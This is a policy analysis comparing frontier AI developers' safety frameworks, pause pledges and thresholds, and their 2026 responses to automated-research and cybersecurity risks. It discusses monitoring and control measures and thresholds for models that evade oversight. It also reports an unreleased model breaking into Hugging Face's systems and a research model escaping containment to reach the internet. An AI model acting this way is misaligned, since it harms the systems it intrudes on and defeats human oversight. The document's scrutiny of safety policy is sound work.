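Much of the anger at version 3.0 concerned what Anthropic had led people to believe. In 2023, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger defended the approach in a post called *RSPs are pauses done right*. When a critic complained that Anthropic had not made clear when it would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment from the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him up so that he could not follow the Sirens' song.

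Hubinger has since said that he was describing where the lines were, and that he never claimed Anthropic would not move them. That is a fair account of what he said. But a line that Anthropic could move once it got there was of little use to listeners who wanted to know whether the company would stop.

Other Anthropic employees conceded more. Karnofsky wrote that people could easily have got the impression that the promise was binding, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". Drake Thomas said that the first policy and many statements by staff in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgment and included himself in the criticism. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself had always described the policy in weaker terms.

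Anthropic's defenders point out that the promise was never absolute. METR's original proposal suggested that developers include an exception for cases where others pressed ahead. A developer using the exception should first have exhausted other ways to prevent the risk, and should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. From the start, Anthropic reserved the right to amend its policy, and the 2024 footnote added an exception.

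The footnote is a weaker defense than its proponents suggest. It applied only if a rival had passed a threshold or was about to, and Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is now willing to cross one first. The 2023 policy made an exception only for an extreme emergency, and in February 2026 Karnofsky did not think the risk from AI was even high. The critics are therefore right that Anthropic withdrew something it had promised in 2023, though the 2025 version of that promise had a large exception that few people had noticed.

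The drafting history strengthens the critics' complaint. According to Thomas, many Anthropic staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025. Karnofsky began arguing for it in February. In May, Anthropic published version 2.2, which still opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. The company had not yet decided to change course, and Mowshowitz wrote that the board had approved the new version only very recently. But outsiders relying on that commitment could not have known that the person working on the policy full-time wanted to remove it.

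People may have relied on the promise when making decisions. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who researches AI governance, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used it to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. Thomas agreed that it had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the claim about voluntary commitments, because he thought the commitments were meant to make similar rules easier to pass into law.

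Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to pause merely because it had once said it would. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought abandoning it was right, but wanted the company to be held accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz was glad that Anthropic had announced the change before it had to break its word, but argued that it should now describe its plans as intentions, which readers should trust only as much as they trust the people in charge. He also promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for a long time and the pause significantly hurt the company.

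### Why GovAI warmed to the new policy

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about version 3.0 because they thought that, without the pause commitment, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive as they studied the details, mainly because they thought the Roadmap and Risk Reports added significant value and helped make up for what Anthropic had removed. They were also less worried than others about the loss of the pause commitment, since they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause and the footnote had made the promise conditional.

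They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise and pause, which the company believed would make it lose its place at the frontier. It could keep the promise and use the footnote, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and offer something else. They preferred the third because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment the company would not follow. They also valued the reports on internal models, which no other frontier company produced in a structured way.

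The comparison is persuasive if those were the only choices, but Anthropic could also have kept a narrower promise. For example, it could have promised to withhold a model from the public until outside reviewers accepted its safeguards, while continuing research. That would have addressed the worry about losing the lead without leaving every decision to the company. Williams and Freund themselves thought Anthropic could have bound itself further without giving up much, by guaranteeing minimum staffing or funding for its Roadmap goals, or by requiring board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

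Williams and Freund withheld a final verdict because much depended on how Anthropic carried out the policy and how its competitors responded. Many companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. Williams and Freund hoped these companies would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmaps, but feared that some would treat the withdrawal of the pause commitment as permission to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return.

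## Did Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI loosen their frameworks as well?

Google DeepMind loosened its framework on one central point. In 2024 it wrote that it would put a model's development on hold, or take other steps, if protections were not ready, but by September 2025 it had removed that sentence. Over the same period it covered more risks and set stricter conditions for releasing models. Meta's 2026 framework is stricter than its first in most respects, but its promise to stop development is less clear. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did not initially promise to stop developing a model. It now does, but it has deleted the figures that outsiders could have used to check its compliance.

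The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts assessed AI companies, reported that Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, had "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally". That finding depends on a few sentences in each framework.

### How Google DeepMind dropped its hold on development

In version 1, Google could add protocols instead of a hold, but only ones that kept models from reaching a critical level without appropriate security. In version 2, dated 4 February 2025, Google wrote that if the available protections might not be sufficient, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". The new wording improves on the old by stating that a hold would end once Google could apply adequate protections. But it did not require a hold, and Google had removed the security aim that limited its other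 options.

Version 3, published on 22 September 2025, does not mention a hold. Google instead lists conditions under which it considers the risk acceptable when a model has passed a threshold. To continue developing the model, Google needs only adequate security for the weights. It needs protections against misuse only when it releases the model. These conditions imply that Google should not keep developing a model it cannot secure, but Google no longer says it would stop. It also introduces the conditions with "for example", which leaves room for others. Google can accept weaker security than it recommends if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

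Google deleted "for example" in version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, so the conditions now read as a complete list. This tightens the framework, though Google left it out of its list of changes. In the same version, Google added that it may decide on specific protections only when a model reaches a threshold, because it cannot always anticipate what more advanced models will need. That is realistic, but an if-then commitment is meant to settle the safeguards in advance, before the company has a valuable model on hold until they are in place.

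| Version | If protections are not ready during development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Hold, or add protocols such as more precise tests | The same choice |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | The response plan "may" include a hold | For general release, an internal body must accept the case that the model is safe |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | No mention of a hold, but security must be adequate | The same review for every external release, and for large-scale internal use of models that speed up AI research |
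| 3.1 (April 2026) | As in 3.0, with a complete list of conditions | A review at new, lower thresholds too, and for "high-risk" instead of large-scale internal use |

The reviewers were therefore right about Google DeepMind's rules on development. The pledge was weak to begin with, but Google softened it in February 2025 and dropped it that September. Their finding does not hold for releases, where Google's rules became firmer with each version. The only new exception, a modest one, lets Google skip its full capability tests before giving a model to a few trusted testers, if it judges that the risk would be acceptable even for a model that had crossed a threshold.

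A strict release rule does not make up for the lost sentence, because theft or sabotage can happen before release.

### New risks, higher security and fewer numbers

Google's list of risks grew over the same two years. Version 2 extended the biological category to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and added a section on "deceptive alignment", the danger that a model deliberately undermines human control. But it removed the autonomy threshold, which covered a model that could acquire resources and run copies of itself on rented hardware. Google said in a footnote that the new section covered most of that risk, and that misuse of such a model called for only modest security.

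It gave no such explanation for another removal. Version 1 had two biological thresholds, one for helping amateurs with known threats and one for helping experts with novel ones. Version 2 kept only a threshold for helping people with few resources, which version 3 extended to those with "low to medium" resources. A model that helped a well-equipped expert create a new pathogen, but was of little use to anyone else, would have crossed a threshold in 2024 but might not now.

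Version 2 also recommended a security level for each misuse and AI research threshold, which version 1 had not done. Google DeepMind (2025) listed this first among the update's main changes. On RAND's scale, Google recommended level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that substantially accelerate AI progress and level 4 for models that can fully automate AI research. This made the framework more definite, but the levels for misuse were low, since the first step above ordinary industry practice in version 1 had corresponded to about level 3. Google reasoned that the amateurs who would gain most from a weapons model are unlikely to be able to steal one, and that better cyber defences might offset some of the damage from a stolen hacking model.

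Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in version 3, which is the clearest evidence that the frameworks did not simply get weaker. Five months earlier, OpenAI, which competes with Google for many of the same customers, had made the opposite decision about the same risk by dropping persuasion from its framework. A model crosses Google's new threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts and this could reasonably lead to severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory and does not specify the contexts. Even so, it cannot release a model that has crossed the threshold until an internal body accepts its safety case, a structured argument that the company has reduced the risk to an appropriate level.

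Version 3 was also less precise than version 2 in several places. Google DeepMind (2025) described its definitions as "sharpened", but the company had removed most of the numbers from them:

- **AI research.** In version 2, a model crossed the lower threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate AI progress substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3 gives no figure and requires that the acceleration has already happened. A model that could double the pace of research no longer counts until Google has used it to do so.
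- **Cyberattacks.** Version 2 had one threshold for cheap, automated attacks on poorly defended organisations and another for cutting the cost of major attacks by a factor of ten. Version 3 has a single threshold without a figure. In one respect it is stricter, because Google now compares the model with a world without generative AI, where it had previously compared it with the AI tools of 2024.
- **Testing.** Version 2 replaced version 1's fixed testing intervals with "regularly". Since version 3, the company has had to assess a new model before its first external release, and later versions if their abilities have grown materially.

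Google strengthened the framework more clearly in version 3.1. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, identifies the Tracked Capability Level, a threshold for harm that is significant but not severe, as one of two main changes. Google set one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it now has to review a model's safeguards before the model reaches the critical threshold.

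The other Tracked Capability Level concerns stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and use what it knows about its surroundings. In version 3, Google called its approach to such models "illustrative only". It now promises to assess them periodically, including when only its own staff use them, and to add safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable.

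Google also removed a second, higher level at the same time, which covered models that might undermine human control even while Google monitored their written reasoning. Google had never had a remedy for such models and had listed the problem as future work. Stronger protections now depend on a model crossing one of the AI research thresholds, and Google has no separate threshold for when monitoring stops working. In its list of changes, Google says it merged the old misalignment section into another one, but doesn't mention dropping this level.

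The second main change is a new standard called Security Level 2+, which applies to all critical misuse thresholds. It builds on RAND's level 2 by adding protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups. Possible measures include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and round-the-clock incident response. Eleven months earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of insiders that its security standard had to stop. Google still only recommends its security levels, however, and can decide that less protection is adequate.

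Google has also become vaguer about who makes these decisions. Version 2 named three internal councils that could approve a response plan, while version 3 referred to "the appropriate governance function". Version 3.1 adds a section on governance, but it is one short paragraph that names nobody. The Future of Life Institute complained that it was unclear which body at Google could halt a release independently of the company's executives.

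### Meta's promise to stop

Meta made the most direct promise of the three. *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, in Tom's Guide, described the company's first framework, from February 2025. If a model reached the high-risk threshold, Meta would restrict access to it and not release it until safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate. If a model reached the critical threshold, Meta would stop development and let only a few experts use it.

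In version 1.1 of its framework, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) dates to 14 July 2025, Meta still promised to "stop development" if a model reached the critical threshold and the company could not mitigate the risk.

Meta released its second framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in April 2026 alongside a new model, Muse Spark, which Meta said it had evaluated extensively under the new rules, according to Fortune (2026). The framework repeats the old sentence about the critical threshold almost word for word, but at the end Meta now promises to "implement the measures outlined" in a separate table. The reviewers probably based their finding on this passage.

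The change makes the promise less prominent but does not prove that Meta withdrew it, because the strength of a promise to take the listed measures depends on what those measures are. Meta also states more broadly in its introduction that if a model would substantially contribute to one of the threats it has identified, Meta "would deploy or develop the model when safeguards are defined, implemented, and validated". Read literally, this means that Meta would pause development until the safeguards are ready. The statement also covers more cases than the old promise, which applied only to critical risks that Meta could not mitigate. But Meta wrote "when", not "only when", so it could argue that it was describing its usual order of work. It is fair to call the promise "weakened", because Meta no longer states it in a clear public sentence, but these passages do not support calling it "voided".

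Meta lowered its thresholds in the same revision. In version 1.1, it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, and it now asks whether the model would "substantially contribute" to one. If a model gave a group most of the help it needed for an attack, but the group could have found that help elsewhere with more effort, Meta could have argued under the old wording that the model fell short of the threshold. That would be much harder to argue now.

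Meta called the new framework "significantly updated and more rigorous", and most of the additions support this. The framework covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promises to publish a report with each frontier release, giving its test results, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It must disclose in these reports any signs of scheming and any evidence that training may have taught a model to obscure its reasoning. It must also run preliminary tests before trying out a more capable model on a small share of its users, when companies often treat a product as unreleased.

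Meta is less forthcoming about models it uses only internally. It will assess them regularly but send summaries to the authorities only "as appropriate". Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk, who reports to that officer, makes the final decision to release a model.

### xAI's rules on development and release

xAI's (2025) draft framework, published on 10 February 2025, committed the company to very little. It applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI wrote that safeguards were adequate only if a model's scores on certain tests stayed within limits, which it had not yet set. One of its example limits was 65% on a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. GPT-4, then almost two years old, had scored 82.2% on the same set. The draft also allowed for releasing a model if the benefits outweighed the risk shown by a test.

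xAI's draft did not promise to stop developing a model. Its closest provision was an emergency measure for a system already in use, which xAI "would temporarily fully shut down" if letting it run would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe.

xAI had promised an updated version within three months and took just over six. In the version of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) changed "would" to "may" in the sentence about shutting down a system. It made the same change in its promises to suspend dangerous users and to notify law enforcement. It also dropped the rule that safeguards were adequate only within the stated limits, along with proposed tests of whether a model seeks power or resists correction.

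xAI did, however, apply the framework to its current models and set two numerical conditions for releasing them. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure. The second condition is very lenient, since a model that lied 49% of the time would pass. The first is more useful, but an average over xAI's own questions does not show whether a persistent attacker could get an answer by rephrasing.

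| xAI's text | Shutting down a dangerous system | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2025 | "Would" | Adequate safeguards, judged by limits that xAI had yet to set |
| August 2025 | "May" | Two numerical limits, though benefits could outweigh a bad result |
| December 2025 | "May" | The same |
| June 2026 | "May" | xAI must judge the risks acceptable, which is also a condition for development |

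In December, xAI (2025) revised its framework to comply with California's Senate Bill 53. The framework had previously focused on events that could kill more than a hundred people or cause over $1 billion in damage. xAI replaced this with the law's definition of catastrophe, which includes death or serious injury to more than fifty people. The company also committed to checking a model for risks such as evading oversight before using it extensively in-house.

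The text that took effect on 30 June 2026 is very different. xAI (2026) borrowed much of its terminology from the European Union's code of practice, including a new risk category, harmful manipulation. The company "will only proceed" with developing, releasing or using a model if it judges the model's systemic risks acceptable. It dropped the clause that let benefits outweigh a bad test result. It also named insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats its security must address, whereas earlier versions mentioned only a "motivated non-state actor".

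The rule on development is firmer than anything in Google's current framework. But xAI does not publish what it counts as acceptable. It refers to thresholds and risk tiers without giving them, and it removed its two numerical limits and the names of the tests. Outsiders could have run MASK on Grok and compared the result with the old limit, however lenient, but they cannot tell whether xAI has kept to the new rule. xAI also deleted a section on information it might publish, such as test results and the share of its code that its models write, although it had never promised to publish any of it.

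The reviewers were right not to count xAI among the companies that had retreated from a pledge to pause, because it had never made one. But they criticised xAI for having no procedure that connected a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, four weeks before xAI adopted its present rule, which makes that connection in principle.

### The five developers compared

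The table below compares each developer's first framework, or draft in xAI's case, with a later text: version 3.4 for Anthropic, version 2 for OpenAI and Meta, version 3.1 for Google DeepMind, and the June 2026 text for xAI. It separates the rules on development from those on release because Google DeepMind loosened one set and tightened the other. "Unclear" means either that a developer loosened some provisions and tightened others, with no clear net effect, or that the wording is too ambiguous to tell.

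| Dimension | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Unclear | Looser | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter |
| Height of thresholds | Looser | Unclear | Unclear | Tighter | Unclear |
| Rule on stopping development | Looser | Unclear | Looser | Unclear | Tighter |
| Rule on release | Looser | Unclear | Tighter | Unclear | Unclear |
| Strength of safeguards | Looser | Tighter | Tighter | Unclear | Tighter |
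| How binding the wording is | Looser | Looser | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Frequency of testing | Looser | Looser | Looser | Unclear | Tighter |
| Disclosure | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter | Tighter | Looser |
| Dependence on rivals | Looser | Looser | Looser | Unclear | Unchanged |

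## What did developers do in 2026 when their thresholds came near?

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that they had reached one of their most serious thresholds, and each slowed part of its work. Anthropic's policy did not require it to slow down, while OpenAI's framework called for a halt, though the company largely decided what to pause and when to resume.

Anthropic's threshold concerned AI that speeds up AI research. The company rewrote it three times between February and July, and in November it declared that it had met the latest version.

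### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds for AI research. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could replace a junior researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress. At AI R&D-4, Anthropic needed stronger security and a written argument that it had reduced the main dangers from a model with misaligned goals to an acceptable level.

Version 3.0 replaced both with one threshold, for models that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. A model that could replace only a junior researcher no longer crossed any threshold for AI research, although Anthropic now discusses the danger of misaligned models in its Risk Reports.

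Readers soon noticed that the new wording could mean either that AI doubles the pace at which models improve or that it doubles the productivity of the people who improve them. In version 3.1, in April, Anthropic chose the first meaning, which makes the threshold much harder to reach. The company wrote on its website that this did not significantly change the substance of the policy, though in the changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

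Version 3.4, in July, dealt with a more difficult case, in which good ideas are running out and progress would fall to half its usual pace without AI, but AI tools make up the difference. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, yet models improve no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the same trend might continue. It wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors ever faster, and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

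That is a coherent reason, but the revision still raises the threshold. In the example, AI systems would already be doing much of the research, and people would find it harder to check their work whether or not the overall pace had changed. Anthropic now counts an acceleration only if it meets three conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and at twice the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
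- Automated research or engineering plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The other way for a model to reach the threshold is to replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a cost within a factor of five of theirs.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling productivity

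Anthropic illustrates the idea with "effective scaling", which multiplies the growth in compute by the gains from better algorithms. In its example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and algorithms three times as efficient, so effective scaling is 3 × 3, or 9-fold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one. Because each year's growth multiplies the last, the result is 9 × 9, or 81-fold, rather than 18-fold.

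AI can speed up work on algorithms much more easily than it can speed up the building of data centres. If compute still grows threefold, better algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold:

| Source of progress | Normal year | Year at double the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Better algorithms | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Effective scaling | 9-fold | 81-fold |

Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much more research labour that would take. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so thinking faster does not speed up discovery by the same factor. In a simple economic model where labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of discovery grows with the square root of each. Tripling the pace without more compute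 for experiments therefore takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI would need to multiply labour by four to nine at first, and by perhaps ten later, as researchers use up the easier ideas.

The April clarification mattered a good deal because Anthropic rejected a reading under which it would have met the threshold once AI had made its researchers twice as productive. Under the reading it chose, it could still have been far from the threshold at that point.

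### From "not crossed" to "met"

On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It said that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The report covered much the same danger that Anthropic would have had to address if it had declared the threshold crossed.

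In its first Risk Report, published the same month, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a survey about internal use of its models. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR still accepted the conclusion because evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do this work.

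By Anthropic's second Risk Report, in August, its tests had become less useful. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the best task-based tests had saturated, meaning models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before. In the public version of the report, it wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

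Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR could read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From the private figures, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would mean effective scaling of about 76-fold, against 81-fold at the threshold, a difference too small to matter given how imprecisely AI progress can be measured.

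Anthropic's public statement was accurate as a central estimate, but readers needed to know that the estimate was almost two, since the threshold was two. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low. It thought it plausible, however, that those models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

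### What METR could and could not publish

The review was part of a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and interviews with researchers. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

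Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that the estimate was uncertain, and that METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR's main analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9, but the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tasks were. Anthropic had also improved its models relatively slowly for a time before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger than it was.

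METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. That figure was a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, though it is close to the tenfold increase in labour that Cotra calculated.

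Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason has some merit, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research could cause the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial interests, and readers cannot tell which reason explains any particular redaction.

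Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material. She concluded, writing in a personal capacity on 6 November, that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her conclusion is compatible with her colleagues' doubts about July because she was looking at evidence up to October.

### A determination in a securities filing

Anthropic disclosed its own conclusion in documents for investors as it prepared to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared the successive versions. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had occurred in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it wrote that it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future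 models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the policy allows for an acceleration that Anthropic only expects. This provision is sensible because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would apply its safeguards too late.

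Expectations are harder for outsiders to check than past results, however. METR could examine the acceleration that had already occurred, but it could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. Anthropic did not say in the filing which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

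### What the old and new policies required

Meeting the upper threshold in version 2.2, from 2025, would have had serious consequences. That version measured the threshold differently, as growth of about 1,000-fold in a year in the effective training compute of the world's most capable model, so Anthropic could meet the 2026 threshold without having met the 2025 one. But version 2.2 also required Anthropic to show that it was far enough below the threshold, which would have been hard for a company that privately thought it might already have doubled its pace.

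| Question | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How well must Anthropic protect the weights? | At least to ASL-4, against theft by states | No fixed level, but it must pursue ambitious security research |
| What must it do about misaligned models? | Argue that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Log critical development work, test models' behaviour and report what it finds |
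| Must it wait if safeguards are not ready? | Yes, unless it uses the footnote on rivals | Only if it is clearly ahead, or if all relevant competitors have strong safeguards that it has not matched |
| Who checks from outside? | Experts give input, and a third party reviews compliance with procedures about once a year | A disinterested reviewer assesses a heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model past the threshold |

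Version 2.2 set out in detail how Anthropic would pause training if ASL-3 security was not ready, but it had no equivalent passage for ASL-4. Anthropic would still have been bound by its general promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and by its duty to describe the required safeguards before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold. Anthropic based its determination on future models, so these rules would have applied first to training those models. Karnofsky doubted that security against states could be achieved in time, so Anthropic would probably have had to pause, invoke the footnote or amend the policy.

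Under version 3.4, Anthropic has to work towards goals it set itself. Williams and Freund describe this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, using AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Another was the automated search for jailbreaks that Anthropic completed in October. These goals are useful, but Anthropic can continue training while it works on them.

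Anthropic has not settled whether its determination triggers the stricter parts of the policy, and said in the filing that it was still evaluating the implications. If Anthropic maintains that no existing model has crossed the threshold, it could have met the threshold as a company without triggering compulsory outside review. Its promise to delay if it is clearly in the lead is broader, because it also applies when Anthropic "will imminently develop" such a model. The next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, six months after the last.

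### How OpenAI responded to a Critical rating

OpenAI reached its most serious level in cybersecurity two months before Anthropic's announcement. Its framework required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified good enough safeguards and security, but the framework did not define what would be good enough.

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework because its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also attributes the rewrite to an incident during testing, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because it had underestimated what the model could do.

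OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, that was meant to prepare models for release, and put its largest training run on hold. It also began monitoring the internal activity of its most capable models at every token, the unit of text that a model processes, and aimed to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI made it compulsory for reinforcement learning on any model at least as capable as one it calls Sol, and had applied it since 7 August whenever Astra used tools. Few measures in any developer's framework have such a clear overhead, and no published rule required OpenAI to adopt this one.

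OpenAI acted before it had confirmed the rating, which was more cautious than the framework required. The scope of the pause is harder to reconcile with the framework, which refers to halting further development, because OpenAI stopped only some of its training. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. It was still training its most capable models on 20 September, when it paused that work again.

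OpenAI described this second pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI paused because containment had failed, not because a model had reached a capability threshold.

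In the same document, OpenAI introduced safety cases, in which staff must use evidence to argue that a model is safe enough. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. This tightens its practice, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before OpenAI decides whether to release it. But OpenAI announced these rules separately from its framework, and readers of the framework alone still cannot learn what safeguards a Critical model needs.

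OpenAI has released the Astra models to the public. In December, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both. The framework allows development to continue once OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, so the releases do not show that OpenAI broke its rules, but outsiders cannot check whether it followed them because there is no published standard to check against.

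### Who assesses the risks at OpenAI?

Any such standard also depends on the people who apply it. The *Financial Times* reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed catastrophic risks and designed protections against them. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the company's head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

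Both accounts say that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for particular risks, such as biology and cybersecurity, but they disagree about whether a preparedness team still exists. Specialists who work alongside the people building the models may spot problems sooner. Constantin worried that no single team would see all of a model's risks, which matters when one model is dangerous in several ways. OpenAI's answer, a single head of safety, partly addresses that concern. The reorganisation alone is poor evidence that OpenAI had become less careful, because it does not show whether anyone did less work on risk.

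### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, until January. The company wanted the time to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

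The 14-day wait addresses the same danger as the automated R&D threshold, since it slows how quickly one model can help build the next. But Amodei described these measures as voluntary, unilateral steps that he hoped to formalise over time, not as requirements of the Responsible Scaling Policy. He saw them as first steps towards principles he was proposing for legislation, which include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that stopping or pausing AI development altogether was infeasible and undesirable, though Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

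*Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. So small an effect is plausible because the delay applies to one company's next training run, while smaller experiments and other companies' work continue. The estimate does not measure what Anthropic said it wanted from the delay. If the company used the six weeks to make the model much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon. But the estimate does count against treating the delay as a substitute for the old commitment to pause until the safeguards were ready.

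### How much did the frameworks decide?

The frameworks helped the companies recognise when they had a problem. OpenAI slowed down when it suspected that Astra had reached a level the company had defined in advance, and Anthropic announced its delay 20 days after declaring its threshold met. But the companies decided most of the response themselves. OpenAI's framework gave it a reason to halt but no standard for resuming, and its September pause was unrelated to any threshold. Anthropic's policy expressly allowed it to pause but did not require it to.

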